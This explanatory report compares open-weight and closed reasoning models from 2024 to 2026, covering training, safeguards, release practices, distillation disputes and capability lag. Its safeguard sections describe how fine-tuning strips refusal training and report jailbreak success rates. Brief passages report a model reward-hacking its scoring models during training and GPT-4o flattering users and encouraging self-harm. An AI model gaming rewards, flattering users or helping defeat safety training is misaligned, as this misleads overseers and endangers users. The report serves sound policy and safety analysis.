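# Open-Weight and Closed Reasoning Models, 2024 to 2026: The Gap Between Them and Its Consequences for Safety Evaluation

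## What open-weight, closed and reasoning models are

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Both kinds include reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. The first prominent examples were OpenAI's o1, a closed model, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

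How people can access a model determines what an outside safety tester can examine, what a malicious user can change, and whether the developer can do anything about those changes afterwards.

### Weights and what a download allows

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to its target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

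This spending produces a file, often a fairly small one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights) in a file of about 61 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Other models are far bigger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave a size of 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone may download it, but few people own the hardware to run it.

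A model's weights can't produce text without the architecture, which specifies how the network's parts connect, and the inference code, which runs the network. Developers of open-weight models normally supply both. Someone who has all three can run the model without the developer's knowledge, keep confidential data on the premises, inspect the network's internal states and pass copies to others.

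People who have a model's weights can also alter them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data or rewards. Unlike prompting, which changes only the text a model receives, fine-tuning changes the model itself. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft medical notes, and a language community might adapt one to a language that large companies neglect, but fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals.

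### Openness as a range

*Open-weight* and *closed* are convenient labels for ranges on a longer scale of access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and drew on a gradient of access that the researcher Irene Solaiman had proposed. The table below follows Bengio and colleagues' version of that gradient and takes its fully open example from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

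| Level of access | What the level adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing for outsiders; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | People can use the model through one particular app | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Other programs can send requests, so a tester can automate thousands of questions | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning by API | Customers can train their own version on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
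| Open weights | Anyone can run, inspect, alter and copy the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek-R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Outsiders can trace behaviour back to the training data | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Fully open | The same, without limits on use | OLMo (Ai2) |

The largest step on this scale is from fine-tuning by API to open weights, because control then passes from the developer to whoever holds the file. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) singles out the weights, of all the components a developer might publish, as the key to repurposing a model. Data and code matter more for understanding the model. For instance, a researcher who has the training data can check whether it included the questions in a test.

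Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also publishes an Open Source AI Definition. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must therefore release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

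That last requirement is a compromise because it asks for a description of the data, but not always for the data itself. The organisation defends the compromise in its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, arguing that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* reserves "fully open source" for releases that include all the training data. Most well-known downloadable reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, meet neither standard.

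### How a reasoning model works

Developers first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The training that turns it into a reasoning model comes afterwards, and relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave an unusually full account of the procedure for an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero:

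1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task, and an instruction to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. It produces 16 separate attempts.
3. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the reasoning is sound.
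4. The program compares each attempt with its group. The attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
5. The algorithm raises the probability of the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, within limits that keep any single change small.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the right layout. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so each correct attempt has more influence on the weight update than each wrong one. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves.

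DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's attempts also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length, and began to include checking and backtracking. The text a model writes while working through a problem is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which some developers show to users and others hide. DeepSeek added further rounds of training for DeepSeek-R1, partly because the experimental model's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

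A model performs computation for every token it writes, so a longer reasoning trace involves more computation, and each new token can build on the intermediate results already written. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to work at low, medium or high reasoning effort, which the user selects with a line of text. On the 2025 AIME, without tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at the three levels. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% at high effort, beating the larger model at medium effort, but it used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average.

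Higher reasoning effort helps less on questions that depend on knowledge. On MMLU, a broad examination of academic subjects, gpt-oss-120b gained only about four points between low and high effort. In a simulated airline customer-service task, the smaller model did worse at high effort than at medium. *Medmarks* (2026), an independent suite of medical tests, also found better results at high effort, but it found "overthinking" too, in which the gpt-oss models used more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Because the same weights can look mediocre or excellent depending on how much computation the model could use, a score for a reasoning model means little unless the tester reports that amount.

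### Two kinds of safeguard

Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse. *Model-level safeguards* are safety behaviours trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 partly with a scoring model it built from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. *System-level safeguards* are controls outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, monitoring of use, identity checks and account bans.

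Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so every downloaded copy has it at first, but a user with the weights can undo it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards and that developers can at best make this laborious. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken refusals.

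Developers cannot rely on system-level safeguards once they publish a model's weights. They can release a filter with the weights, but users can leave it off, and people who run the model themselves have no account for the developer to ban. Partly for this reason, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card". It also warned that some businesses would have to rebuild the protections included in OpenAI's own products.

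DeepSeek's tests give some idea of how much the outer layer can contribute to safety. Its service checks each user's query against a list of sensitive keywords, sends flagged conversations to a second model for review, and withdraws those that fail. DeepSeek-AI tested R1 on 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, with and without this system. The weights alone gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, and the full service 8.5%. When the testers added "jailbreaks", wordings designed to get around refusals, the rates were 85.9% for the weights alone and 4.3% for the full service.

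The company produced these figures itself, using its own questions. The filter also raised refusals of the plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, did better than R1 without the filter, giving unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak questions. So what a developer trains into a model still matters, at least against users who only prompt it.

### Four hard cases

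**An open-weight model behind its developer's filter.** Someone who uses R1 through DeepSeek's service is still using an open-weight model, because the label depends on whether the weights are available, not on how a user reaches them. But they get the safeguards of a closed service, and comparisons that ignore those safeguards are misleading. In the jailbreak test above, OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for unfiltered R1. DeepSeek could test o1 only with whatever protections OpenAI had placed around it, so the fairer comparison is with DeepSeek's filtered service, which gave unsafe answers 4.3% of the time. How o1 would have done without any protections is unknown.

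A model can remain closed even if customers can fine-tune it. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API without giving them the weights. The developer can screen the training examples, monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model and shut it down. However, Casper and colleagues note that several studies have shown that models are vulnerable to tampering through such services. Keeping the weights private preserves the developer's system-level safeguards, but does not by itself guarantee that model-level safeguards will hold.

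Some developers offer a model by API before they publish its weights. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, a deadline it met, according to SemiAnalysis's inference dashboard (2026). The French company Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Each model was closed until its weights were published, whatever its developer had promised, because the developer could still have changed its mind. Mistral also improved its model between the preview and the release, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* (2026), so test results from early October may not hold for the published weights.

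Some open-weight models have restrictive licences. Mistral's licence lets companies modify Large 4 and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to sell access to it as a service needs a separate agreement. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Neither model is open source, because open-source licences don't allow such conditions. Open source also requires detailed information about training data, so gpt-oss doesn't qualify despite its permissive Apache 2.0 licence, because OpenAI describes its training data only in general terms. Licences offer weak protection against misuse. They can deter companies concerned about legal risk, but they can't stop someone from running a copy, and *Beyond the Binary* judges that terms against misuse are often hard to enforce.

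### Release is irreversible

A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but no one can withdraw them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk from open weights. The position is notable because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, builds large models itself.

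Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how a developer loses control over a model once its weights are published. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If a similar fault had been found in gpt-oss-120b after its weights were published in August, OpenAI could have released a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from a single hosting site.

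Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one surviving copy. Closed weights could also become public if someone stole and published them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

Testing before release has to establish more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If the developer of a closed model misjudges a danger, it can tighten its filters the following week. But before publishing an open-weight model, a developer has to judge what people might do with the weights for as long as copies exist, including with modification methods not yet invented. OpenAI therefore tested both the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release and versions its own staff had fine-tuned to be harmful.

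## How the two groups of models developed, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, but did not publish its weights or training method. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and a detailed account of how it had trained the model, which allowed other companies to copy the method or build on the model.

Open-weight developers were already close behind on ordinary language models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared leading open and closed models on a composite of four benchmarks. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, scored 39.9, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o that December. By then o1-preview had set a higher standard, but DeepSeek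 now had a strong base model to build R1 on.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer finds a better way to train models and pulls ahead, then others work out the main ideas and catch up. They chose their benchmarks partly by taste and concede that developers can train specifically for public tests. The scores are therefore better evidence of the order of events than of the exact size of any gap.

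### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. The company reported 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and a rating of 2,029 on the programming-contest site Codeforces, against o1's 2,061. R1 was weaker on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, scoring 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from official reports because it had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. Some independent support came a week after release, when R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

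Reinforcement learning alone had produced the experimental R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* sets out four further stages that led to the finished model:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this set.
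2. The company ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which stopped the model from mixing English and Chinese.
3. It had the resulting model attempt a larger set of questions several times each and kept only correct, readable answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection.
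4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable problems with general requests, for which separate scoring models judged helpfulness and safety.

The last round ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the scoring models only in the final 400. With longer use, the model learned to earn high scores from them while its programming got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. A competitor who read DeepSeek's paper could learn this without trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later extended to cover R1, says that scoring models become usable only once the earlier rounds have made the reasoning robust.

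The problems were not especially hard to gather. DeepSeek used fewer than 90,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic for the reasoning part of reinforcement learning. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check whether they were correct.

DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes trial runs on a smaller model and the training of the base model, V3, which DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It is roughly the cost of adding reasoning to a strong model the company already owned. Other companies could also start from V3, because DeepSeek had published it as well.

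The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists R1, R1-Zero, several smaller models and samples of the data as released. Without the full dataset, nobody could repeat the training exactly. But Guo and colleagues argue that the important ingredients are hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation is unnecessary. A well-funded competitor could obtain all three ingredients.

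### The releases that followed

The table lists the main open-weight releases from R1 onwards. The date is when people could first use or read about the model, and the last column shows when the developer released the weights.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Licence | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | MIT | At launch |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | At launch |
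| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 1 trillion | Modified MIT | At launch |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | By June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 753 billion | MIT | 16 June |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own | 27 July |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | At launch |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | 753 billion | – | Later, after safety tests |
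| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 6 October 2026 | – | Mistral's own | 29 October |

R1 first changed expectations about price. A January 2025 newsletter in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research institute Epoch AI, described R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier and colleagues recall that the stock market fell sharply but soon recovered. Meta's Llama 4 then disappointed many users, but in May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1 that closed the initial gap with o1.

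That same month Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, made Claude Code generally available. Claude Code is an agent, a program in which a model carries out long tasks by writing files, running commands and reading the results. R1 was poorly suited to such work because DeepSeek had not trained it to use tools. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but commercial focus had shifted from mathematics problems to agents.

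Moonshot released five models in its K2 line in under a year, according to Crypto Briefing's *Moonshot AI Ships Kimi K2.7-Code*: the original in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and the programming model K2.7-Code in June. Cloutier and colleagues think that by August, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models in early 2026 were four months behind closed models on average.

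The Chinese company Z.ai also improved its model without a new base model. GLM-5.3 started from the same base as GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis's dashboard quotes the company's statement that "every gain comes from post-training". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters, on a widely used index of benchmarks. Z.ai held back the weights for testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

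Accounts of these releases disagree on some details. GLM-5.2 has two plausible release dates. According to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, Z.ai opened the model to subscribers of its programming service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June, when people could first download it. For Kimi K3, Fortune (2026) gave 2.7 trillion parameters when Moonshot unveiled the model. Once the weights were out, Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, gave 2.8 trillion, as did Willison. Lv also called the licence a modified MIT licence, but Willison compared its text with the K2 licence and found that Moonshot had dropped that description.

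Developers now often release the weights of their largest models some time after launch. Mistral waited 23 days, Moonshot 11, and Z.ai three with GLM-5.2. A delay briefly makes the developer the only seller and leaves time for fixes and tests. The GLM-5.3 delay is the only one that the developer attributed to safety.

### Developers that changed course

Meta reversed its policy on open weights twice. It was the leading American publisher of open weights until Llama 4. VentureBeat said that model received a mixed response, with some users alleging that Meta had gamed the benchmarks. Meta hired heavily and reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang. Its next major model, Muse Spark, which Axios reported on in April 2026, was closed. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* interprets this as an attempt to chase Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta then returned to open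 weights with Muse Glimmer.

The second reversal came in August. Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, then five days later announced a return to openness and released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a laptop. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to release the weights of the stronger, still-closed Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

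Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave political reasons in a 6,500-word essay. He argued for American open models and criticised US restrictions that he believes help foreign competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Analysts suggested commercial motives. Constellation Research pointed to the rising cost of running models and to businesses' wish to control the models they use. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, saw a way for Meta to get its software onto hardware it does not control. These explanations are compatible. A small model fits Patience's particularly well because it runs on other people's computers and Meta does not pay for the electricity.

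OpenAI's change was narrower, because it added open-weight models but kept its flagship models closed. The gpt-oss release was its first of an open-weight language model since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned the release for July 2025 and then postponed it. VentureBeat argued that Chinese releases such as Z.ai's GLM-4.5 were putting pressure on American developers to compete. Altman had announced OpenAI's original decision before GLM-4.5 came out, so that model cannot explain it, though R1 may have contributed.

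Some companies that already published weights have become more restrictive about who may profit from them. Under Moonshot's K2 licence, a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the model's name. The K3 licence also requires businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Mistral's licence for Large 4 has a similar rule. Both companies still let ordinary users download and modify the weights.

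By contrast, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as having "no regional limits". But Willison notes that the company has not published the weights of GLM-5V-Turbo, its recent model for images. Like Meta, Z.ai seems to decide for each model whether to publish the weights.

### How distillation works on a reasoning model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Reasoning traces are unusually good training material because they show the student the steps that led to a result, including false starts and corrections, which an ordinary answer leaves out.

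DeepSeek demonstrated the technique on its own model by fine-tuning six existing open-weight models on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the standard versions.

The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total. DeepSeek-V3's initial training used more than 3,000 times as many. The expensive part is producing many attempts and finding the ones that work. The teacher's developer has already done this, so the student's developer only has to train the student to imitate the successful ones.

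Distilling a closed model is harder because the developer may not see the full reasoning trace. The developer can ask the closed model, called the teacher, to write a plausible line of reasoning for an existing answer. It can also use the teacher's scores as rewards in the student model's reinforcement learning, or have the teacher write new practice tasks. In these last two uses, the student may never train on the teacher's answers, which makes the teacher's influence hard to detect in the finished model.

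Companies routinely distil their own models. Meta made Muse Glimmer by distilling the larger Muse, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Anthropic describes the method as legitimate and widespread. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

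The alleged campaigns differed greatly in size and aim:

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic believes it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for reinforcement learning, and harmless rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, tool use, programming and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents and the coordination of tools |

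Anthropic attributes the traffic to the three companies with "high confidence", citing IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and allowed it to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

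The evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome, since it competes with all three firms and supports US export controls on advanced chips. It argues that China's rapid progress doesn't show that the controls are failing, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Others dispute whether the conduct is unusual. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it in a years-long debate over where normal industry practice ends and fraud begins.

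In its R1 paper, DeepSeek responds to a related suspicion, that it trained on text from OpenAI's models. It says it trained the V3 base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from those models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This defence doesn't address Anthropic's charge, which concerns deliberate requests to Claude.

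### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

The available evidence about the effect of Claude's outputs on the accused companies' models is indirect, and Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" does not quantify that effect. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, once with Claude's outputs and once without, and only the accused companies can do that for their own models.

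Judging by the number of exchanges, distillation could have mattered more for some companies than others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's main fine-tuning set, while Moonshot's 3.4 million were more than four times that number and MiniMax's 13 million were about 16 times. The comparison is rough, because a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges and some requests to Claude were only for a grade.

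R1-Zero is the best evidence that distillation alone does not explain the open-weight models' progress. Its large improvement on the AIME came from reinforcement learning, without reasoning traces from a teacher model. The base model had already seen worked solutions on the web, some of them written by other models, but most of the gain came from a method that DeepSeek published and that others could use without access to any closed model.

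The case that distillation helped is stronger for agents. Few web pages show how to complete a long programming task with tools, and Anthropic says that the campaigns concentrated on these skills. MiniMax allegedly switched quickly to the newer Claude, which also suggests that its staff valued the data. Distillation probably brought some open-weight agents to market sooner. This claim is weaker than Anthropic's, and it does not necessarily apply to every developer. For instance, Anthropic's post does not name Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was among the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

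Cloutier and colleagues count distillation and reverse engineering among several ways ideas leak, and they expect rivals to copy each advance eventually. Published research also helps rivals do this. With the K3 weights, for example, Moonshot released a technical report and three of the software systems it had used for training.

### Commercial reasons for opening or closing the weights

Closed developers need to recover the cost of research, and exclusive access to a better model lets them charge more. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue in the 15 months after it made Claude Code generally available. They write that this success has also created a fear that profit margins would collapse if open-weight models remain good enough at a fraction of the price, because customers may come to see models as interchangeable.

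The difference in price is large. Willison recorded these prices in June and July 2026, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (most hosts) | 1.40 | 4.40 |
| Kimi K3 (most hosts) | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | 5 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 |

Prices per token can mislead because some models use more tokens than others for the same task. GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task on the index that Willison cites, compared with 24,000 for MiniMax-M3, another open-weight model. But GLM-5.2 would have to use nearly six times as many output tokens as Claude Opus before its output cost the same.

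Not every buyer chooses on price alone. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, yet their firm preferred Fable for daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. A closed developer can therefore keep customers after a competitor matches its scores, at least for a while.

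Developers who publish weights have to earn money in some other way. Moonshot and Z.ai both sell access to their own models, and Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 before releasing its weights. But other firms can host the same weights. Willison found nine hosts for GLM-5.2 soon after its release and seven for K3 on the day its weights came out. This competition helps explain why Moonshot's licence lets it bargain with its largest resellers. Most K3 hosts charged the same price as Moonshot.

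Some customers prefer open weights because nobody can cut off their access. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that in June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic suspended access to Fable. The suspension was temporary, since Cloutier and colleagues were using Fable in August. Still, it gave businesses outside the United States a reason to keep a model on their own machines, and it made Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits" more attractive to them.

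### How much people use open-weight models

Total use is hard to measure because people who run a model themselves do not report it to anyone. Download counts, such as the 3 million a month that Casper and colleagues report from one hosting site, indicate use only partially, because a company may download the same file many times and one download can serve thousands of users.

Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. This comparison somewhat overstates Fireworks's relative volume, because the OpenAI figure is almost five months older and excludes ChatGPT.

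Token counts are also a poor measure of value. At GLM-5.2's list price for input alone, 40 trillion tokens a day would cost $56 million, or about $20 billion a year. Fireworks' customers probably pay far less on average, through discounts or by using smaller models. Still, the token count shows that by mid-2026 businesses were using open-weight models on a scale comparable to that of a leading closed service. Cloutier and colleagues would not have said this of R1 a year and a half earlier.

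## How far open-weight models lag, and how the lag is measured

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by four months in early 2026, but other estimates vary widely. On some tests open-weight models have matched the leading closed models on release, and on at least one they had still not caught up after 11 months. Part of this variation reflects real differences in capability, because open-weight models have come closer in mathematics than in hacking. The rest depends on which tests people use and what they count as catching up.

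### Lag in time and gap in score

An open-weight model's capability lag is the time from the date a closed model first scored as high on the same test to the open-weight model's release. The score gap is the best closed model's score on a given day minus the best open-weight model's score that day.

When a closed developer releases a much stronger model, the score gap widens immediately, but the lag barely changes because it is measured at a level of performance that open-weight models have already reached. A lag of four months therefore doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months.

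Testers also have to decide which release date to use. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users 11 days before it published the weights. The later date is the right one for assessing what people could do with a downloaded copy, and using it makes the lag slightly longer.

Kimi K2 Thinking shows how badly lag and gap can diverge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated it in November 2025, the month of its release. CAISI reported these scores, among others, as percentages of tasks solved:

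| Test | Domain | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 |

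Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests but trailed it by 33.5 points on Cybench. On MMLU-Pro it scored less than a point below Claude Opus 4. Despite that small gap, the lag on that test was at least five and a half months, because Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May 2025. Leading models had similar scores near the top of MMLU-Pro, where months of progress add very little.

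### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI reduces its dependence on any single test by combining many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. Epoch has also measured the lag in narrower areas:

| Published | What Epoch measured | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | About 7 points |
| May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |
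| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | – |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months | – |

The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found GLM-5.3 to be the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI built the index to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. The furniture test is much smaller, with 60 photos from three builds.

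Epoch AI has also estimated a longer lag for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor. In August 2025 it found that such models matched the best closed models' performance within a year. Someone with a home computer may therefore have to wait several months longer for that performance than a company that can run Kimi K3.

Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is an average of the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag was the time elapsed since that date. Averaging over every day includes the months in which open-weight developers release nothing better, which a calculation based only on release days would miss.

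#### A worked example

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has 151.6 points in Epoch's table. GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0. The first closed model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5 points. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or about five months, on its release date. Without the release of a better open-weight model, the lag would have grown to 191 days by 28 May.

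The score gap moved less smoothly than the lag. On 20 April the highest-scoring closed model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7 points, about 6 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4 points, which widened the gap to almost 8 points but increased the lag by only three days.

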